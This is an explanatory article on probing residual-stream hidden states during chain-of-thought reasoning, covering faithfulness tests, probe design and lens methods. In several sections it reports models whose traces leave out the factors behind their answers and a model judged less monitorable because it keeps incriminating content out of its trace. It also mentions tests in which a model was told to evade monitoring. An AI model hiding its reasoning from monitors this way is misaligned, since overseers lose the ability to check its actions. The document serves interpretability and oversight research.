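# Probing the Residual Stream During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

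## The residual stream, the written reasoning and what faithfulness means

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer a question, which researchers call a chain of thought, or trace. For each token of the trace, the model also computes a stack of vectors, which are long lists of numbers that users don't normally see. Someone with access to the model's weights can record these vectors and train a small model, called a probe, to predict things such as an intermediate sum, the final answer, or whether the prompt contains a misleading hint. Probing a trace means making these predictions as the text unfolds and comparing them with what the model has written so far.

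The comparison matters because people want to use the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. Chains of thought began as a prompting technique, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that write long ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from researchers at several AI companies and institutes, point out that this training mostly rewards the final result. It shapes the reasoning text only indirectly, through the text's contribution to a rewarded answer. So the trace may contain things that a polished reply would leave out, such as an intent to cheat, but the training doesn't ensure that the trace is complete.

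### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, called the embedding, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part (often called the "MLP", for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token's position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value at one token position and one layer is called a hidden state.

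Write $x_t^{l}$ for the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$. Leaving out the rescaling that most models apply before each part, one layer does this:

$$u_t^{l} = x_t^{l-1} + \sum_h a_h\big(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_t^{l-1}\big), \qquad x_t^{l} = u_t^{l} + m\big(u_t^{l}\big)$$

Here $m$ is the feed-forward part and each $a_h$ is one of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the hidden state at each position $s$ by a matrix $W_V$, averages the results with weights $A_{t,s}$, multiplies that average by a second matrix $W_O$, and adds the product at position $t$. The weights depend on how well the content at $t$ matches the content at $s$, and are zero whenever $s$ comes after $t$.

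Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward parts, and said that larger models were still far from understood. But the additive structure is part of the architecture, so larger models have it too. Anyone decoding a hidden state can therefore expect information that one layer adds to stay in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The individual numbers in the vector have no special role, because rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers look instead for directions in the space, which has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

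After the last layer, a matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to sample a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process at the next position.

### Up, forward, and never down

The hidden states form a grid. Suppose a model is working out 17 × 6 + 5 and has written "102 + 5 =". In a model with three layers, the grid for those four tokens looks like this:

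| | "102" | "+" | "5" | "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next token sampled | "+" | "5" | "=" | "107" |
| layer 3 | $x_1^3$ | $x_2^3$ | $x_3^3$ | $x_4^3$ |
| layer 2 | $x_1^2$ | $x_2^2$ | $x_3^2$ | $x_4^2$ |
| layer 1 | $x_1^1$ | $x_2^1$ | $x_3^1$ | $x_4^1$ |
| embedding | $x_1^0$ | $x_2^0$ | $x_3^0$ | $x_4^0$ |

GPT-3 had 96 layers, so a trace of a thousand tokens in a model of that size would leave 96,000 hidden states to examine.

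Computation runs up each column, layer by layer, and forward from column to column. It moves forward through two channels, the text and attention. In the text channel, the token sampled at the top of one column becomes the embedding at the bottom of the next. Attention lets layer 3 at "=" draw on the layer-2 states of all the earlier tokens as well as its own, so information can travel along a trace without the model writing it. For example, if the layer-2 state at "5" already contains the sum 107, the "=" column can use it before 107 appears in the text.

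Attention can carry unwritten information to later positions and higher layers, but never to lower layers. Korbak and colleagues observe that sampled tokens are the only route from a late layer back to an early one. A result that forms in layer 80 can feed layers 81 and above at later positions, but if the computation needs the early layers again, the model must first reduce the result to a choice of words in the text. In a model with $L$ layers, any strictly sequential computation longer than about $L$ steps must therefore pass through the trace. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, collects the theory behind this limit. A transformer of fixed depth cannot solve some inherently serial problems in a single pass, but generating text gives it an effective depth that grows with the length of the text.

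Korbak and colleagues base an argument for safety on this limit. On hard enough tasks, models *need* to reason in text, which people can read by default. On easier tasks, models may still have a *propensity* to reason in text, but this is a weaker basis for safety because training could remove the habit without making the model less capable. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even when models need to reason in text, only some of the reasoning is guaranteed to appear there. The incriminating part may be easy enough for a model to do without writing it down.

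How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down depends on how many layers it runs in sequence for each token, and architectures can change that number. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so allow more steps of computation before the next token. Several of the safety experts in that report worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might loop the layers many more times.

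Earlier positions have no access to later text, so the hidden states at token 40 are the same however the trace continues. Researchers can therefore save a finished trace, run it through the model again and recover the hidden states from when it was written, up to small numerical differences. A probe at token 40 cannot be picking up an answer written at token 400, but it can easily be picking up one written at token 30.

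### Three things "faithful" can mean

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition they borrow from earlier work on interpretability. This definition covers at least three separate claims, and some can be true while others are false.

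Calling written reasoning faithful can mean three things. *Dependence* means that different written steps would have led to a different answer. *Attribution* means that the text names the factors that drove the answer. *Timing* means that the text shows that the model has committed to an answer when it does so, and does not go on presenting the question as open.

Suppose the prompt for a multiple-choice question contains a stray tag marking C as the correct option. The model writes four sentences of algebra that end at C, and answers C. When an experimenter rewrites the algebra to end at B, the model answers B, so dependence holds. But without the tag the model would have chosen D, and the trace never mentions the tag, so attribution fails. The example leaves timing open. If the model would already have chosen C when made to answer before the first line of algebra, and stuck with it, then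 the trace presents C as a discovery four sentences after the model chose it.

Written reasoning can be harmless even when the answer doesn't depend on it. A model that can already name the capital of France may write a sentence stating it before answering. Deleting that sentence wouldn't change the answer, but the sentence misleads nobody. According to Lanham and colleagues, post-hoc reasoning, which a model produces after its conclusion is settled, may still be faithful. They add that reasoning may be unfaithful even when it drives the answer.

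People also disagree about which omissions make a chain of thought unfaithful. Some omissions are inevitable, because the written reasoning is always shorter than the computation behind it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer.

### Tests that use only the text

Researchers first went after these questions without looking inside the model at all. They changed the prompt or the trace and watched the answer.

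The hint test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). Turpin and colleagues planted a bias in the prompt, for instance by reordering the options in the worked examples so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their chains of thought gave other, plausible-sounding reasons and didn't mention the pattern. This is a test of attribution, in which the experimenter knows one factor that moved the answer, having planted it, and checks whether the text mentions it.

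Lanham and colleagues measured how much a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to act as a helpful assistant, eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged only four sentences. In one test, they cut the trace after each sentence in turn and made the model answer at once, which is called forced answering. In another, they replaced a sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue from there. For both tests, they plotted how often the answer matched the original answer against how much of the trace came before the cut or mistake, and used the area over the curve as a score. A score near zero means the intervention rarely changed the answer.

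| Task | Score, cutting the trace | Score, adding a mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on the easy science questions. LogiQA was unusual because the reasoning barely improved accuracy there, yet the answer depended on it more than it did on any other task except algebra. A model can therefore depend on reasoning that barely helps it. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, presumably because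 the larger model could already answer without the text.

Two further experiments tested whether the trace helps in a way readers would miss. Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy nearly unchanged, which is evidence against a hidden code in the wording. Replacing the trace with rows of dots brought no gain over answering directly, so this model was not using the extra tokens merely as time to compute. Pan and colleagues cite later experiments that found the opposite: models solved hard problems while producing only dots. They interpret the dots as supplying computational depth, but the grid suggests a more modest interpretation. A dot carries no result back down to the early layers, so adding dots widens the grid, allowing more parallel computation, but barely lengthens the longest sequential chain.

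These were short traces from a 2023 model. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models whose median traces ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong option, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times, and a second language model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. Traces did so in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged hints about unauthorised access to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but hints that the model had given that answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

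The ranking of the hints is probably more informative than the percentages. A different automatic classifier, run on the same cases, put the overall rate at 82.6%. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while a 2025 study had found 39%. He attributes the higher figure to blunter hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. The measure of influence is also somewhat noisy, since a model may switch to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint, leaving no influence to acknowledge.

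Neither kind of test reveals much about timing. Forced answering comes closest, but it records what a model answers when interrupted, which may differ from what it was about to do. Lanham and colleagues call the underlying problem a key limitation of their work. They had no separate way to observe the model's internal reasoning, so they could not know whether the text matched it.

### Why the text may not be enough

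GPT-6 Astra provided a practical reason for wanting internal readings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI based much of this on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. Even so, it concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond examining the chain of thought.

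The decline also shows up when nobody asks the model to hide anything. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), testers gave a second model Astra's trace and asked it questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted change in the task had influenced the answer. The second model did worse on Astra's traces than on Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter traces and more often left them empty or nearly empty. In several test environments, the gap largely closed when the testers compared traces of equal length.

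In two environments it did not close. One used health questions, and the planted change was a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers in aggregate, but the rationale in the trace looked independent of it. This failure of attribution in a 2026 frontier model is much like the one Turpin and colleagues provoked in 2023. Oddly, Astra's final answers cited the planted opinion more often than Sol's did.

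OpenAI lists activation monitoring, which means reading the model's internal vectors while it runs, as one possible complement to reading the trace. Its appeal is clearest when the trace is empty, because a text monitor then has no reasoning to read, but the model still computes hidden states at every layer for each token of the prompt and the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether those states contain the missing factor in a form that a probe can detect. Outside researchers have to run most such experiments on open-weight models, whose hidden states they can record.

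## How probes are trained on a reasoning trace

To train a probe on reasoning traces, researchers have a language model write out answers to a set of questions, record its hidden states, label each trace, and fit the probe to predict the label from those states. The language model's weights stay fixed. What a high score means depends on the details of the setup, and a careless setup can produce a high score for uninteresting reasons.

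In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the whole procedure to two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They wanted to know how early in a trace a probe could predict which option the model would eventually choose.

### Traces and hidden states

Boppana and colleagues used 5,280 exam-style questions in 57 subjects from the MMLU-Redux benchmark and 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. Every question has four options. The models answered through a commercial service that returns only text, so the researchers presumably got the hidden states afterwards by running the saved traces through the open weights. They recorded the hidden states at every layer for every token.

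For a model with 60 layers and 7,000 numbers per hidden state, saving the hidden state at every layer and token of a single 2,000-token trace yields 840 million numbers. Many researchers therefore keep only some of the layers or positions. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) kept three late layers from each of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They still collected 1.77 million hidden states per layer for Llama from 9,120 questions.

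Which token positions a probe uses depends on the research question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, wanted to know whether a model's answer could be decoded before the model had written any reasoning, so they used only the last token of the prompt. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave their probe one token of the trace at a time. Boppana and colleagues gave theirs all the hidden states up to some point in the trace, which lets it combine information from different tokens.

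### What the label asks

Suppose the correct option is B, and the model reasons for a page and answers D. A probe for the model's final answer should output D. If it can do so early in the trace, the hidden states already contain information about that answer. A probe for the correct answer should output B. If it succeeds on questions like this one, the model had information that its answer didn't reflect. A probe for whether the trace is correct should output "wrong", but it might do so from signs that the question is hard, without distinguishing B from D.

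The model's final answer and the correct answer are easy to confuse as targets because they often agree. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe trained on one target will also score well on the other. The two differ only on questions the model gets wrong. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on the model's final answer, but in an experiment on stopping traces early, they scored them against the correct answer, since someone who cuts a trace short wants the answer to be right.

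Probes can also be trained on other labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas labelled each hidden state in a trace by whether the model gave the correct answer when that state was copied into a second run, in which it had to answer the same question immediately. Replacing a hidden state in one run with one from another is known as activation patching. They contrast this with the approach of Zhang and colleagues, who used the correctness of the model's own answer as the label. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used the intermediate values of a calculation. Their small model reasoned in vectors instead of text, but the same labels work for written reasoning whenever the true value after each step is available.

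The format of the label also matters. Cox and colleagues used two-option questions, randomised which option was A and which was B, and labelled each trace by the meaning of the answer, "yes" or "no". If they had used the letters, a probe might have scored well by detecting the model's tendency to say "A" regardless of the question. But letter labels let Boppana and colleagues run the same probe on both of their benchmarks, because the options were A to D in each.

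Both studies sampled the model's text with some randomness, so the model may answer the same question differently on another try. The final-answer label therefore applies to a single trace rather than to the question. A trace may also have no usable label, for instance if it hits a length limit before giving an answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas capped their traces at 400 tokens, and Llama hit the cap on 511 of the 9,120 questions.

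Researchers usually label every prefix of a trace (the text from its start up to some token) with the trace's final answer. If a trace ends in D, the prefix ending at its tenth token is labelled D, even if nothing in the model favoured D at that point. A probe may therefore get an early prefix wrong because the model had not yet formed an answer.

### Splitting by question

The researcher trains the probe on some of the data and tests it on the rest. The data should be split by question rather than by token, because hidden states from the same trace come from the same text about the same subject and so resemble each other. If token 200 of a trace is in the training data and token 201 is in the test data, the probe can identify the trace and output the label from training without learning anything that would help with a new question. The same problem arises when different traces of one question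 are split between training and test data.

Mehrafarin and Konstas divided the questions for each task into five groups and scored each group with a probe trained on the other four. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper on detecting misuse, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also kept any prompt from appearing in more than one of their training, validation and test sets.

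Boppana and colleagues held out 528 MMLU-Redux questions for testing, which left at most 4,752 for training. The traces contain far more tokens than that, but each trace has just one final answer, so the probe trains on only a few thousand independent labels.

### Three probe designs

Logistic regression is the usual choice for a single hidden state. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and turns it into a probability:

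$$p = \sigma\big(w^\top \tilde{x} + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the standardised hidden state: the researcher subtracts the training-set mean from each dimension and divides by the standard deviation. The vector $w$ has one weight per dimension and $b$ is a constant. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

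where $y_i$ is 1 or 0 depending on the label of example $i$. The first part is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part keeps the weights small, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training data, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. If there are four options, each one gets its own weight vector.

In Mehrafarin and Konstas's data, only 17% of Llama's hidden states had the label 1. They discarded enough of the others to balance the training data, but kept the natural proportions in the test data. They scored the probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a positive example than to a negative one (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*). Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

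A simpler design skips the fitting altogether. Cox and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the training examples that ended in "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = \cos(x, w) = \frac{x^\top w}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

The score $s(x)$ is the cosine of the angle between a new hidden state and the direction $w$. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, with the "yes" examples averaging $(2,1)$ and the "no" examples averaging $(0,1)$. Then $w$ is $(2,0)$. A test state $(1.5, 2)$ has length 2.5, so its cosine with $w$ is $(1.5 \times 2 + 2 \times 0)/(2.5 \times 2) = 0.6$.

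The score of 0.6 means little on its own, though it may look like a fairly clear "yes". The point halfway between the two averages, $(1,1)$, has a higher cosine, about 0.71, even though the test state is closer to the "yes" average. The test state scores lower because the cosine divides by the state's length, and its second dimension, which is unrelated to the label, makes it long. Cosine scores are useful for ranking states, and AUC measures only the ranking.

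Logistic regression and the difference of means can produce very different directions from the same data. Suppose the first dimension contains the label plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. Logistic regression will give the second dimension a negative weight, because subtracting it removes the noise from the first. The difference of means will give it a weight near zero, because both classes have the same average there. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared their probes' weights with the direction along which the classes actually differed, and the median cosine was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The weights classify well but are a poor guide to how the classes differ, so they built their interventions from class means instead. This is also a reason for caution with steering, where researchers add a direction to the hidden states while the model writes.

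Both designs look at one vector at a time, which is a problem if the useful information sits at a few tokens and nobody knows which. One can average the hidden states, take the maximum in each dimension or keep only the last token, all of which *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares. The attention probe instead learns which positions to weight. Kramár and colleagues credit the single-head version to Kantamneni and colleagues, and Boppana and colleagues used it on their traces. In its basic form, the output after $t$ tokens is

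$$f_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \alpha_s \, v^\top x_s + b, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp(q^\top x_s)}{\sum_{r=1}^{t}\exp(q^\top x_r)}$$

Training fits a query vector $q$, which scores how much each position should count, and a value vector $v$, which scores the evidence for the label at each position. With four options, there is one value vector per option.

If three tokens have attention scores of 0, 0 and 2, exponentiating gives 1, 1 and about 7.39. Dividing each by their sum, 9.39, gives weights of about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. If the tokens' votes are −1, −1 and 2, their plain average is zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50% when $b$ is zero. The attention probe's weighted sum is about 1.36, which corresponds to roughly 80% for the same $b$.

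The probe's attention shows where the probe draws information about the label, but the language model's own attention heads may attend to other positions.

An attention probe also takes little compute to run while the model writes. Kramár and colleagues point out that a program doesn't have to recompute the softmax, which turns scores into weights, from scratch for each new token. It can store the sum of the exponentiated scores and the corresponding sum of weighted votes, and add one term to each. On DeepSeek-R1, attention probes predicted the final answer well, while linear probes on single tokens did little better than guessing.

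### Training on random prefixes

A probe trained only on complete traces can learn to give almost all the weight to the last tokens, because nearly every trace ends with a statement of which option the model has picked. The probe would do very well on complete traces, but would have learned little that helps at token 50, before that statement appears.

Trace length is also a problem. In the three-token example, the third token got 79% of the weight. If another 100 tokens follow, each with an attention score of 0, its weight drops to about 7%. A probe trained only on long traces would learn scores that suit long traces.

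Boppana and colleagues dealt with this by cutting each training trace at a random point and training the probe to predict the final answer from the part before the cut. They then tested the probe on every prefix of the held-out traces. For each prefix, the probe gives a probability for each of the four options, so each trace yields four curves that track these probabilities over the course of the text.

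Cutting the trace at random points doesn't stop the probe from using the text. Many prefixes still contain a sentence like "so C looks right", and detecting such sentences improves the probe's accuracy. Success before any such sentence appears is more interesting, though the hidden states may reflect what the model is about to write rather than a settled decision.

To combine traces of different lengths, researchers often plot accuracy against relative position, such as 10% or 50% of the way through. This works for finished traces but not for live monitoring, where the final length is unknown. Boppana and colleagues also report a single number, macro accuracy, which averages over all positions within each question and then over questions, so that long traces don't count for more than short ones. The average includes the end of the trace, where the answer is usually visible in the text, so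 a high macro accuracy doesn't by itself show that the answer was decodable early.

### Picking the best layer

If a researcher trains one probe per layer and reports the one with the best test score, the result is inflated. Suppose the true accuracy is 60% at each of 50 layers and the test set has 100 questions. The measured accuracies would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If these chance errors were independent across layers, the best of the 50 probes would score around 71%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors are correlated and the real inflation is smaller.

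The remedy is to choose the layer on a separate validation set and use the test set once, at the end. Kantamneni and colleagues chose among probing methods this way, and warned that choosing by test score could have misled them. Similarly, for each group of questions they held out, Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the penalty $\lambda$ using only the other four groups.

Other work on traces is less strict about this. Cox and colleagues report the layer with the highest AUC on their 500 test examples, and Boppana and colleagues report the best layer's test accuracy for each training setting. This probably matters little for their main claims. With 500 test examples split evenly between two classes, a useless probe's AUC varies by about 0.026 from sample to sample, so picking the best of a few dozen layers might raise it from 0.5 to about 0.55. Most of the AUCs that Cox and colleagues report are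 above 0.9, but gaps of two or three points between models or layers are less reliable.

### Checking a probe

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time, a probe that always predicts "yes" is 80% accurate but has learned nothing from the hidden states. For questions with four options, Boppana and colleagues put chance at 28% rather than 25%, presumably because the models chose some letters more often than others. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes other baselines, including training the probe on a randomised version of the model, since probes can do fairly well even with random features.

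A probe might also beat the baseline by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became dominant, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

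| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy and made it far more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain the probe, but it didn't reliably help.

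Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe used them as a shortcut.

A control task of this kind needs inputs that recur, such as the word "dog" appearing in both training and testing, so that the probe can show it has memorised their labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still recommends the check, but describes it more loosely as assigning random labels to inputs. If each question in a reasoning dataset gets its own random label, and the test questions are new, the probe can't use the labels it memorised in training. Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random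 labels and found that it predicted the model's final answer at chance, with an accuracy of 28.24%. They take this as evidence that their real probes extract information already present instead of doing extra computation. But even a very powerful probe would have scored at chance on that test, so the result is little evidence of how much computation the real probes do.

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to traces more convincingly. In their data, patching works more often with hidden states from early positions in the trace, so a probe could do well from position alone. They tested this with two controls. In the first, they gave all the states at a given position the same random label. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but scrambled which questions succeeded. For Llama, the real probes averaged an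 AUC of 0.84, against 0.62 and 0.55 for the controls, so position helps a little, but most of the signal comes from elsewhere. Qwen's probe failed on questions about causal judgement, where its AUC of 0.52 was slightly worse than the first control's.

Control tasks have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74% on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, which would make it look unselective, although other tests in the paper pointed the other way. The paper questions whether control accuracy comes entirely from the probe, because hidden states contain information about which word is present, and that information also helps with the random task. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and are less straightforward to extend to whole sentences.

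Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, or how much *capacity* it should have. Belinkov cites Pimentel and colleagues, who argue that the most complex probe available gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. Hewitt and Liang worry that if the hidden states preserve the whole input, a strong enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. In a reasoning trace, the hidden states encode the question, so a probe that was itself a capable language model could solve the problem and "decode" an answer that the original model never computed. People who want to know what the model has computed therefore prefer simple probes. A single-head attention probe is still fairly simple, since it only takes a weighted average of linear scores.

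A probe can score low because of its training settings, even when the hidden states contain the answer. In Boppana and colleagues' search over training settings, the best macro accuracy on DeepSeek-R1 was 88%. With the same hidden states and a learning rate 100 times smaller, it was about 25%.

Testing on a new task can show whether a probe has learned something general. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on MMLU-Redux and tested them on GPQA-Diamond without retraining. The probes scored 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS, and further training on about 20 of the new questions hardly changed either figure. Some of the drop from the original benchmark may be due to question difficulty rather than poor transfer, since the model may not settle on an answer to a harder question until late in the trace. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested transfer between every pair of their 25 tasks. The transferred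 probe beat chance in 587 of 600 cases for each model, but often not by much. For Llama, the average AUC was 0.71 between tasks that needed the same type of reasoning and 0.65 between tasks that didn't.

### Decodable and used

A probe can pass all of these checks and still pick up information that the language model does not use. Belinkov's review identifies this as a main limitation of the method. The researcher trains the probe on hidden states from an already trained model, and this training does not depend on how the model uses those states. In a trace, attention may copy an option mentioned three paragraphs earlier into the hidden state at a later token, even if the model chooses its answer on other grounds.

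Experiments on older models show that probes can decode properties a model doesn't use. Belinkov describes work by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a grammatical property was the same in every example and so was useless for the task. Probes could still decode the property. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from the hidden states and found that removing some easily decoded ones made little difference to the model's predictions. But Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden states and improved its performance on sentences that tested subject–verb agreement, so in that case the probe had found something the model used. Probe accuracy alone could not have distinguished these cases, and Belinkov recommends intervening on the hidden states to test whether the model uses what a probe finds.

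## Reading hidden states as words

A probe can only detect what its labels cover. If a researcher trains one to tell option B from option D, it won't reveal that the hidden state also contains, say, the name of a country. A lens instead scores every token in the model's vocabulary, which produces a ranked list of words for a hidden state without the researcher having to choose labels in advance. How to interpret that list depends on the lens.

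### The logit lens

The logit lens reuses the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which turns a model's last hidden state, after some rescaling, into token scores. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, applied the same operation to the earlier layers of GPT-2:

$$\text{logit lens}(x_t^{l}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(x_t^{l})\big)$$

In the earliest layers, the top words were sometimes nonsense and sometimes crude guesses with the right part of speech. The guesses improved with depth, and by the middle layers the model's eventual choice was usually near the top of the list. But when GPT-2 had to continue a sentence that repeated the word "plasma", that word reached the top only in the very last layers, even though the repetition was obvious from the text.

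The final hidden state is $x_t^{l}$ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that this assumes a concept in a middle layer already lies along the direction it will have at the output. Nostalgebraist pointed out that a model could violate this assumption by rotating the vector at each layer while still performing the same computation, which would turn the readings into gibberish. In practice, directions tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next, because each layer adds to the vector and can easily learn to leave most of it unchanged.

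Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens worked poorly on several model families. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often just the input token at that position.

The logit lens also favours some words regardless of context. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large amount of text and compared them with the averages of the model's own output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore rank near the top of the list whatever the input text.

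### The tuned lens

Part of the trouble is that the statistics of hidden states drift from layer to layer, so the unembedding matrix receives vectors unlike the ones it normally handles. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix $A_l$ and a learned constant vector $b_l$ for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(x_t^{l}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_l x_t^{l} + b_l)\big)$$

Belrose and colleagues trained $A_l$ and $b_l$ to make this distribution match the model's final output as closely as possible. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the correct answer, training doesn't reward the lens for working out anything the model hasn't. In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the readings were less biased than the logit lens's and closer to the final output. Directions that strongly affected the tuned lens also tended to affect the model's output. A lens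 trained on a base model also carried over to a chat model fine-tuned from it.

But the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which is a questionable goal for anyone interested in intermediate steps. Consider the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". A hidden state containing "spider" is good evidence that the next token will be "8", so training pushes the lens to output "8" instead of "spider". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts with unwritten intermediate steps. They consider it less useful than the plain logit lens for finding those steps. Applied just before an answer in a trace, the tuned lens could make the answer seem to form earlier than it did.

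### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures what a hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later. They nudge a hidden state slightly and work out how the final-layer vectors change at that position and every later one. To a first approximation the change is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. They average this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

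$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(x_t^{l}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l\,x_t^{l})\big)$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. Suppose hidden states have two numbers, and the unembedding matrix reads the first as "cat" and the second as "dog". A middle-layer state is $(1, 0)$, so the logit lens outputs "cat". But suppose the later layers, on average, cancel whatever is in the first number and add the same amount to the second. Then

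$$J_l = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_l \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

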